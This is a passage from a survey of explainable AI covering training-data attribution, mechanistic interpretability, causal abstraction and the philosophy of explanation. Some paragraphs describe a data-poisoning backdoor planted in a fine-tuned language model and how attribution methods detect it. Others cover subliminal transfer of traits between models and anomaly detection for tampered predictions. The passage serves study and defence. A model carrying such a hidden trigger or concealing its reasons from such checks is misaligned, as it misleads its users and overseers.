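The soft margin always rises as the loss falls, so their rankings of the examples must match. The hard margin is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It is in effect a contrast, and it ranks the examples differently from the score alone.

The most striking result is in the last row, where the rankings from one-step methods and influence functions are almost unrelated even for a simple model, although both are meant to find the influential examples. The two figures near zero for removal on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The signs of the influences agreed for only 5% and 11% of the candidates, whereas unrelated measures would normally agree for about half. Something systematic besides the change of intervention probably also affected these results.

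Approximation error also affects the estimates. When Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and compared each estimate with its own reference value, agreement fell as the steps or the added weights grew. But better approximation can't reconcile two methods that estimate different quantities.

Li and colleagues found that the training examples ranked as most responsible depended on whether the behaviour being explained was a language model's answer or the explanation it gave. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, after replacing the answer with a wrong one in 500 examples and the explanation with one from a different question in another 500. Rankings based on the score of the answer were good at finding the wrong answers. Rankings based on the loss over the words of the explanation were hardly better than chance at finding wrong answers, but they found the mismatched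 explanations better than answer-based rankings did.

In another test, 500 planted examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context, which it did in 81% of test cases. Li and colleagues then used TracIn to rank the training examples by their influence on the answer's score, removed the top tenth and retrained the model. The rate fell to 5%, the same as after removing only the 500 planted examples. When TracIn ranked examples by their influence on the explanation's loss instead, it found the planted examples no better than random selection did.

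### How many examples would have to go

One can also look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would have changed the label, instead of giving each example a number. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, propose this as a way to contest automated decisions. In their example, a program gives a student's essay a poor grade. If removing a few training essays would have changed that grade, and a human marker misgraded those essays, the student has a case for overturning it.

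The basic method estimates each training example's influence on the predicted probability, sorts the examples by influence, and adds them to a set until their total estimated influence is large enough to flip the label. An improved version updates the model as if that set had been removed from the training data, recomputes the influences, and looks for a smaller set within the first. The tests used logistic regression on five text classification tasks.

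The improved method found a set for 78% or 79% of movie reviews, depending on the text features used, but for only 9% or 12% of essays. Most of the sets worked after actual retraining. In the worst case, tweets with features from the language model BERT, the method found sets for 90% of the tweets but retraining flipped only 68%. The average set size ranged from 134 to 569 examples, though a few dozen were enough for many inputs. Some confident predictions depended on quite small sets, so the size of the set gives information that the model's confidence doesn't.

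The method would fail on the four-example model. All the estimates there are zero, so they never add up to a flip, and the search would end without finding A and D. Ordinary logistic regression fits no example perfectly, which makes this failure less likely, but adding up separate influences still misses cases where one example can make up for the loss of another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that several sets may each be able to flip a label. Presenting one of them as *the* responsible examples would then be arbitrary, as it is with sufficient feature sets.

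Flipping a prediction can take fewer training examples if they are relabeled rather than removed. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, report that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training examples was always enough to flip a prediction in two-class models with a convex loss. Someone contesting a prediction may find this worrying or useful, but it is a weak explanation if so small a change could flip nearly any prediction.

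### Influence as lost information

Tailor and colleagues leave the loss out of the definition altogether. They score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the output for the input would be without it:

information loss = entropy of the output without the set − entropy of the output with it

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty, but a trained network gives a definite score, which has no entropy. The method therefore replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a model built from the network's gradients that gives a probability distribution for each output. The information loss is then half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances.

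Suppose the weights of the four-example model start out with independent standard normal distributions and the targets contain noise with variance 1. The variance of the score of (0, 1) is 0.31 given all four examples, 0.45 without A, and 0.82 without both A and D. The information loss is 0.19 for removing A or D alone, 0.48 for removing both, and 0.003 for removing B or C alone. So this definition gives A credit even though D could replace it, and it correctly gives the pair more credit than the total for A and D separately.

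The calculation never uses the targets. This has the advantage that an example gets no credit merely for being mislabelled, but it also means that A would get the same 0.19 if its target were −1. Information loss identifies the examples that made the model certain about (0, 1), whichever label they favoured, so it can't explain why the label was +1 rather than −1.

### Responsible examples that do not look like reasons

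Every method in the table except leave-one-out, the influence function and similarity gives D as much credit for the label +1 as it gives A, even though D has the target −1. This is because a linear score with no constant term has to give (0, 1) and (0, −1) opposite values, so the two examples impose the same condition. In a deep network, this kind of connection between examples can be impossible to see.

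The clearest case comes from a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's abilities or traits from apparently unrelated data. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment from that paper. The network classifies handwritten digits and has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. One copy, the teacher, learned to classify real digits using only the ten digit outputs. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial parameters and was trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

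The student was trained without any digit images, digit labels or any of the teacher's ten digit outputs. Even so, it classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

A simplified argument shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the teacher's change from the shared starting parameters, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the three extra outputs with respect to the parameters. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², so it can't be negative. If the teacher took a single step that lowered its loss on digits, to a first approximation the student's step can't raise that loss, and will usually lower it.

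Real training takes many steps, so the argument isn't conclusive. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the time, the student's steps pointed very slightly in a direction that improved digit classification. When they subtracted that component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

If such a student labels a picture as a 7, the noise images are responsible under the definition of influence, because without them the student would be guessing. But nobody could understand the label by looking at those images. The images are also not enough by themselves. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the effect strictly requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters.

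Someone who defines explanation by influence can reply that the definition was meant to identify what caused a label, not to justify it, and that the noise images were the cause. This seems right, but it gives up the hope that people will understand a label once they see the examples behind it. A better reply is that the list of examples is incomplete, because the student's targets came from a teacher that learned from real digits. If we count the teacher's training as part of the training procedure, pictures of 7s are likely to appear among the responsible examples, though an auditor who has only the student's dataset couldn't find them.

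It is uncertain how often this happens outside such experiments. Cloud and colleagues also reported that a language model can pick up a preference, such as a liking for cats, from number sequences written by another model with that preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in the open models they tested, this effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of new parameters. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those used in fine-tuning. The digit experiment doesn't use LoRA, so it is still a counterexample to the idea that responsible examples must look relevant. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for the effect in language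 models but concludes that the explanation doesn't extend to the digit classifier.

The training example responsible for a label can be a poor reason for it and still be what someone disputing the label needs. Yang, Jain and Wallace describe a favourable movie review that their model labelled negative. Removing one training review, a negative review of another film, would have reversed the label. The main similarity between the two reviews was that both mentioned sex and drugs.

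## Explanation as the network's internal computation

The training examples behind a label don't show how the trained network computed it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internals of trained networks to find out which algorithm they carry out. They think an explanation has to describe the steps a network takes, because two networks can give every input the same label for different reasons.

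Two small networks show the idea. Both compute x₁ + x₂, the score of the four-example model, but unlike that model, they have a hidden layer between the features and the score.

| Network | Hidden layer | Score | Hidden layer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late adder | h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ | h₁ + h₂ | 0 and 1 |
| Early adder | s = x₁ + x₂ | s | 1 |

Sufficient feature sets, counterfactuals and Shapley values are the same for both networks because they depend only on the function from inputs to scores. But the networks respond differently to damage. If h₁ gets stuck at 0, the late adder still scores (0, 1) correctly, but it scores example B, (2, −1), as −1 instead of 1. If s gets stuck, the early adder gives every input the same score. Someone who wants to repair or edit a network needs to know which of the two it is.

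### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it looks for, which must meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the method that picks words from a language model's output.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition because there is no aether.
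- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a chain of causes from input to output without gaps. That all metals expand when heated is a law, whereas the story of atoms vibrating harder and moving apart is a mechanism.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could refute.

On one view, a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its behaviour, called its ur-explanation, made up of the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. To measure this, one compares the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer with the network's activations, the numbers its units produce, over a chosen set of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network.

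The explanation "keep the two features separate, then add them" is behaviourally faithful to both adders. It implies that the input (0, 1) produces hidden values of 0 and 1. Only the late adder has these values, so the explanation is explanatorily faithful only to that adder.

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. A complete record of the arithmetic for one input matches the activations perfectly and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. An exact causal model has the same fault. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) turned networks that classify handwritten digits into causal models of the kind Halpern and Pearl use, but with a true-or-false equation for every unit, specifying when it fires. They use these models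 to compute sufficient feature sets and don't present them as explanations.

An explanation that people can use has to leave out some of the network's computation, so someone must check that the simplified account is still true of the network.

### Testing a claimed computation

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simplified account is true. It treats both the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models. The algorithm describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The usual test is the *interchange intervention*, which swaps an intermediate value between two inputs. Suppose the claim is that a network first stores x₁ in a variable V and then adds x₂:

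1. Align V with some of the network's activations. In the late adder, the candidate is h₁.
2. Choose a base input and a source input, here (0, 1) and B.
3. Run the network on the source and record the aligned activation, which is h₁ = 2.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the aligned activation with the recorded one. Since h₂ is still 1, the score is 2 + 1 = 3.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. V becomes 2 and x₂ is still 1, so the algorithm's output is also 3.

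The late adder passes this test, but the early adder fails because s is 1 for both inputs, so replacing it leaves the score at 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests, over many pairs of inputs, in which the two outputs match.

The swap shows more than an older method, the probe, a small model that tries to predict a variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable. But *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that different mechanisms can produce the same probing accuracy.

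In large networks, single units often don't correspond to single variables in the algorithm, so researchers usually first apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for the map that makes the network's outputs after these swaps best match the algorithm's.

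An algorithm can be a causal abstraction of a network without being informative. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), even the set of input-output pairs qualifies, with one variable for the input, one for the output and no variables in between.

### Measuring how much an explanation explains

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and co-workers proposed a different test in 2024, called compact proofs, which uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. One example is a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running it on all of the roughly 17 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is extremely long and requires no understanding of the network. If someone finds that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, we can then prove a bound by checking how much more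 strongly it attends to each number than to smaller ones, and how reliably it copies, without going through every combination. If this account is right, the proof is much shorter and the bound is still high, whereas a wrong or vague account gives a poor bound. We can therefore judge an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

Gross and co-workers trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on this sort of task from 151 random seeds and tried 102 proof strategies on them. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful accounts of it led to tighter bounds.

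The method has also helped with a disagreement between published explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two explanations of how a network solves the same algorithmic task. Each seems valid, but their mechanisms are inconsistent. Wilson Wu and co-workers, who drew attention to the conflict in 2024, turned their own fuller explanation into a proof. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and took about a third as long as checking every input. They could not get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone.

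Such a proof explains why a network is accurate over many inputs. It is less useful for explaining a single label, because the arithmetic for one input is already a short proof of the output.

Proofs must also allow for the worst case. If a score contains 1,000 small errors of plus or minus 1, a short proof has to allow for a total error of 1,000, although the total would typically be around 32 if the errors are unrelated. Gross and co-workers found that the way such errors build up is a key challenge. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, are willing to give up a proof's guarantee. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the center described heuristic arguments, which presume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

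Suppose we want to explain why the squared score of the four-example model averages only 1 over the training data. The squares of x₁ and x₂ average 2 and 1, and each feature averages 0. If the features were independent, the squared score would average 2 + 1 = 3. But x₁ equals the target minus x₂, and the product x₁x₂ averages −1. The squared score includes twice this product, which lowers the estimate to the true average, 3 − 2 = 1. The negative correlation between the features therefore explains why the scores are so small.

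The centre hopes to use such explanations to check whether a network produces a new output for the same reason as its outputs on the training data, which it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. One first explains the network's behaviour on the training data. A new output is suspicious if an explanation can account for that behaviour without accounting for the new output. In the centre's standard example, a model predicts that a camera will show a diamond in a vault. In training, it predicts this because the diamond is there. In a new case, it may make the same prediction because someone has tampered with the camera.

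The four-example model gives the input (2, 1) a normal-looking label, +1, with a score of 3. In this score, x₂ adds to x₁ instead of cancelling the noise in it, so the explanation from the training data doesn't apply. That explanation does apply to the score of (0, 1), which has the same features as A.

Checking the reason behind an output could catch failures that nobody could detect from the output alone. But the 2022 proposal did not include a method for finding heuristic explanations in large networks. An argument can also be misleading if it includes only the connections that push the estimate in one direction. Finally, asking whether two outputs have the same reason assumes that each has a definite reason.

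### Whether there is only one correct account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's ur-explanation is unique. They base this on the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in things like electrons. It says that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason in the same way that a network's success on new data suggests its representations correspond to something in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

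This seems to support the idea of a single true explanation only if successful explanations are rare. If many incompatible explanations succeed, their success can't show that each is close to the true one.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then counted its circuits, the parts of the network that might do the whole computation. The network was small enough for them to try every one.

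For each circuit, they deleted all other units and connections and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. It did so perfectly for 85 circuits. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings between algorithm and network, including some for each algorithm.

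One unit can be interpreted as several different logic gates because its activation is a number, while a gate's output is only true or false. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.25 count as true, and AND if only activations above 0.75 do.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest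 circuit still left more than one explanation.

Some of these accounts may conflict less than their number suggests. The unit with two possible thresholds in effect counts how many inputs are 1, and the OR and AND readings are both coarser versions of that count. A method that allows only true-or-false variables excludes the count, which would unite the two readings. Two circuits can also both be real, because a circuit that still computes XOR after everything else is deleted is sufficient, but the full network may use several such circuits at once, just as one prediction can have several sufficient feature sets. Even so, someone who finds one perfect circuit and concludes that this is how the network works usually claims too much.

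### Any algorithm in any network

The early adder failed the interchange test because its hidden layer doesn't distinguish (0, 1) from B. Suppose we add a second hidden unit, d = x₁ − x₂, with no connection to the output. The network still computes the score in the same way, but its hidden layer now preserves both features. Since x₁ is half of s + d and x₂ is half of s − d, an alignment map can use x₁ and x₂ as its coordinates. If we take x₁ = 2 from B and keep x₂ = 1 from the base, converting back gives s = 3 and d = 1, so the score is 3, as the algorithm requires. The early adder now passes the interchange test as a network that stores x₁ and adds x₂ later, because we added a unit that has no effect on its output.

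Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If there is no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct. The early adder broke this condition until we added d.
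- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

If a hidden state identifies the input, a flexible enough map can combine the swapped variable with the rest of the base state and turn the result into a hidden state that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network.

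Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on untrained networks with random parameters. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. On this task, the most complex maps reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

In another task, language models from the Pythia family read a sentence in which one person gives something to another and have to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to models with random parameters at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training.

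In the experiments, one algorithm for the equality task didn't fit and stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too limited, since the information the algorithm needed did seem to be present in the network.

Allowing only linear maps excludes the perfect matches with random networks. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Linear maps can also give false matches, as the early adder shows. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such false matches in a real language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

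A plausible hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored "carry" for 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotate the activations couldn't produce this change reliably, but adding a linear step in two dimensions did. Yet the model barely needs this supposed carry variable to add. Removing those two dimensions lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

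According to *Parasite Features*, the map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activations. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other shifts the answer by ten. The removal test is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

Researchers disagree about whether such findings are illusions. Makelov and colleagues criticised interventions that rely on activations with no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such activations isn't wrong in itself, and that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it serves a stated purpose.

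Another reply appeals to generalisation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that matching an algorithm under some mapping isn't enough, and argues that only certain mappings let an explanation tell us about unobserved behaviour. Sutter and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the map could be learned from limited data or would work on unseen inputs. But they measured interchange accuracy on held-out examples, so their maps did generalise to new inputs of the same sort. Ruling out these maps would require testing them on inputs of a different sort or after further training.

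Despite these results, there can still be a fact about how a network computes. The full record of the arithmetic is unique, and it shows that the early adder never uses d. The simplified description isn't unique, because too many descriptions pass the usual tests. A successful interchange test is better evidence if an untrained network fails the same test, and if removing the parts in question harms the behaviour.

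### What the internals leave out

Even a complete and correct account of the internals wouldn't explain why training produced them. Both adders fit the four training examples exactly, so gradient descent would stay at either one if it started there. Nothing in their structure shows how they came about. Examples A and D don't appear in the late adder's steps for (0, 1), but without those two examples the four-example model would have given x₂ a negative weight.

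In the hiring example, x₂ is the applicant's sex. An auditor who traced every step would find that the model adds x₂ to the test result, but would still not know whether this removes a bias or introduces one.

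## Explanation as relative to who asks, and the case for doing without it

The definitions so far disagree about what explains a label, but each is meant to hold for anyone who asks. Some writers think this is a mistake, because what explains a label depends on who wants to know and why. Others think people can get what they want from explanations by other means.

### One refusal, three questions

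In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen treats explanatory power as a pragmatic virtue, one that gives people a reason to use a theory but no extra reason to think it true. The next chapter adds a third element to a why-question's topic and contrast class, a relevance relation that determines what kind of reason the asker wants. Someone who asks why a conductor in a power station is warped may want to know what events led up to the warping, what standing conditions allowed those events to warp it, or what function the warp serves.

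An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", and for van Fraassen "because" means only that A is the kind of reason requested. Suppose someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. If the question is about what led up to it, he can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him. If it is about his motive, he has to say that he had no real reason, even though the clatter did wake him.

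To apply this to a loan, suppose the label +1 in the four-example model means that the bank refuses the applicant. Let x₁ be the applicant's debt, measured from the average, and x₂ the applicant's sex. The bank then refuses (0, 1) but approves D, which is (0, −1).

| Asker | Contrast | Kind of reason wanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | approval | something the applicant can change | debt of 0 instead of −2 |
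| Developer | approval | something in the training data | examples A and D |
| Regulator | the same decision for D | a difference between the two applicants | sex |

The applicant and the developer ask about the same topic with the same contrast, so only the relevance relation distinguishes their questions.

Van Fraassen also has rules for judging answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a good answer makes the topic more probable relative to its alternatives, and does so better than rival answers. This rule is hard to apply to a trained model, because anyone who knows the weights and the input is already certain of the label, so no answer can make it more probable. One has to set some of that knowledge aside first, and deciding how much is like deciding what to substitute for an absent feature.

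Much of this is compatible with there being a correct answer. The askers in the table choose the contrast and the kind of reason, but once they have chosen, the answers are facts about the model and its training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of traditional theories can accept this much. They reject the further claim that even after someone has fully specified what needs explaining, the asker's interests still affect what explains it.

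Van Fraassen supports the further claim with a story about a tower. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but this tower's builder chose the height to get a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in 1987 that the builder's wish for such a shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. That seems right, and in the loan case only the choice of question needs to depend on the asker.

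### What people accept as an explanation

Miller's survey of the social sciences also supports relativity, with evidence about how people explain things to one another. *Defining Explanation in an AI Context* (Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow, 2020) lists four of its findings. People ask for contrasts, and they select a few of an event's many causes. They treat explaining as a social act and fit what they tell someone to what that person already knows. They also care less about probabilities than about causes. An applicant who hears that most similar borrowers defaulted will probably still want to know why they defaulted.

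Verma and colleagues illustrate the social finding with a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant already has several. They would tell a novice that the applicant is unlikely to repay the new loan after borrowing so much already. They would tell an expert only that multiple prior loans imply a high risk. In their medical example the expert gets the longest version, so a novice's explanation can be longer or shorter than an expert's. Verma and colleagues invented both examples and did not test them on anyone.

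People also differ in which errors they can tolerate. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on the listed features, so listing one that wouldn't change the decision does harm. The scientist can weed out such features, but would miss a discovery if the list left out a relevant one.

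None of this shows that the audience determines whether an explanation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations based on relationships that still hold when circumstances change. People may find an explanation illuminating because it has a feature that an objective theory of explanation would require anyway.

### A definition by audience, language and purpose

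Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and some purpose. A model is *explainable* if there is such a representation that is accurate, that the audience can understand, and that serves the purpose.

They build a test on this definition, intended for regulators who need something better than "we know it when we see it". Someone who claims that a model is explainable must

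1. divide it into parts, state what each part does, and give evidence for each statement;
2. state how the parts combine, again with evidence, until the account covers the whole model;
3. leave no part and no combination unexplained.

The four-example model passes easily. Its weights show that each unit of x₁ or x₂ adds 1 to the score, and the sign of the score determines the label.

Merry and colleagues also apply the test to PREDICT, a model that estimates five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and is used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. They explain its 12 predictors one by one, combine them into four groups such as demographics and treatment, and then combine the groups. For age, they claim that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8%. They wrote the account for academics who know predictive models, and they treat these readers' acceptance as evidence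 that it works. Acceptance is weak evidence that the readers understood the account, and it doesn't show that a doctor or patient could.

By the same test, feature attributions aren't explanations, because a list of numbers is not a claim about how the model behaves. At most they are evidence for such a claim.

Merry and colleagues' argument is less convincing for densely connected networks. They calculate that even a small one, with 336 connections, has more than 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections, and conclude that no one could find the meaningful ones. But researchers looking for circuits in large networks don't try every subset. A model that fails the test may also still be explainable in some other way, since passing is only a sufficient condition.

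### Whether a pleasing falsehood can count

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that the reason was low savings. The applicant does have low savings and finds this convincing. If an explanation is good whenever it satisfies the person who asked, this one is good, even though the bank's model had no information about savings.

Van Fraassen requires A to be true, and here it is, since the savings really are low. But the savings had nothing to do with the refusal, so the relevance relation has to exclude A. Kitcher and Salmon objected that he puts no formal limits on that relation, so any truth can explain any other. For example, the positions of the planets could explain why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, if the relation were "astral influence". *Explanation from Specification* (2020), which adapts the theory to AI, mentions the objection that the relation is unspecified, but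 also leaves it unrestricted.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this misreads van Fraassen, for whom accepted science determines which factors can be relevant and the context selects among those. No accepted science includes astral influence, so he would reject the question about Kennedy instead of answering it.

This reply deals with the planets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it relies mostly on current science. It gives no guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Explainable AI is in a similar position. Haufe and Janzing could agree on every weight and every training example and still disagree about whether x₂ is relevant, and they have no settled science of explanation to appeal to.

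Merry and colleagues reply more directly by making accuracy a separate condition. The savings story then fails even if the applicant likes it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) goes further. It first defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of something, given a context and a goal. Its revised definition also requires the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably.

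Both additions seem too strong for a definition. A correct account of a refusal can be an explanation even if no one measures its effect on the applicant. For a trained network, proofs are available mainly for narrow claims, such as that certain features guarantee the label. Leue and colleagues concede that neither addition is necessary for something to be an explanation. They want both because explanations based on false information are undesirable, which is a reason to require correctness in a standard for good explanations.

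Separating accuracy from satisfaction answers the objection about savings, but two difficulties remain. One is that Merry and colleagues let the audience decide what counts as adequate evidence of accuracy. They compare this to peer review, in which each field sets its own standards. An audience with poor standards could therefore accept a false account as verified, unless someone else also checks it.

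An explanation can also be accurate and useful but still misleading. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) discusses a bank that could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher salary would have secured the loan, when being white with the same salary would also have been enough. The bank's answer correctly tells the applicant what to change, but it hides the discrimination. The paper proposes requiring an explanation to reveal any prejudicial factors that affect the person, whether or not the person asked about them. This considerably limits how far an explanation can be relative to the asker, who no longer fully controls what is relevant.

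### Meeting the same aims by other means

If explanatory power is only one virtue among others, people can sometimes do without it, though they cannot do without consistency. Van Fraassen's example is Newton, who described how gravity acts but declined to give its cause.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a similar case about machine learning in her 2020 article *Against Interpretability*. She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so no one can tell whether a technical definition captures what people wanted. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified confidence in the outputs or freedom from discrimination. Treating it as the goal makes them overlook other ways to get these things, such as testing the outputs or examining the training data.

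The hiring example from the section on suppressors supports her. The weights were the same whether the model corrected a biased test or repeated past managers' bias, so inspecting them could not distinguish the two cases. Comparing the average scores of the two sexes does, since the averages are equal in the first case and 2 points apart in the second.

But people sometimes need an explanation. A refused loan applicant can't learn from a model's accuracy or average scores what to change or whether the bank made a mistake. Kate Vredenburgh argues on similar grounds that people have a moral claim to explanations because they need them to look after their own interests. Krishnan could respond that a list of changes that would secure the loan doesn't have to be an "interpretation" of the algorithm. But the list is an explanation in the counterfactual sense, so this part of the disagreement seems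 to be about terminology.

### Medicine without a known mechanism

The medical ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models hold them to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy.

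The comparison with drugs is weaker if the only evidence for a model is that it predicts past records well, because in a drug trial researchers give the drug to some patients and see what happens. Rich Caruana and co-workers reported in 2015 that models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

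Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, since those patients would have received the same care. The researchers noticed it because another model trained on the same data had learned the pattern as a readable rule. London can reply that he wants evidence about a system's actual use, and that a trial of the model would have exposed the danger. But the trial would have exposed it by harming patients, whereas someone who read the rule could object before any trial began.

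### Models that need no separate explanation

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop trying to explain opaque models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read directly. An explanation of an opaque model can't be entirely faithful, she argued, because it would then be the same as the model and no one would need the original. So it must be wrong for some inputs, and its user may not know which.

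She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the features are meaningful, as in tables of data about patients or borrowers. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that may use more than 130 factors. A few rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well.

Her argument about faithfulness applies to explanations that are substitute models, but not to every kind of explanation. For example, the statement that x₁ = 2 guarantees example B's label omits nearly everything about the model, but it is still correct because it has no exceptions in the domain.

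Being able to read a model doesn't always explain its predictions either. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 features. Anyone can read each weight and correctly say that the model adds up all the contributions, but most people would learn nothing from this about why it makes a particular prediction. Unless the features fall into meaningful groups, the model probably fails their test. Rudin's group has developed prototype networks for photographs, but the built-in explanations of such networks turned out not to guarantee the label.

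Even a small model can mislead a reader who doesn't know the data, as in the hiring example. Rudin could reasonably reply that the reader can at least see that the model uses sex, and so knows what to ask about the data. With an opaque network, someone would first have to find out whether it uses sex.

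## One trained model or the training procedure

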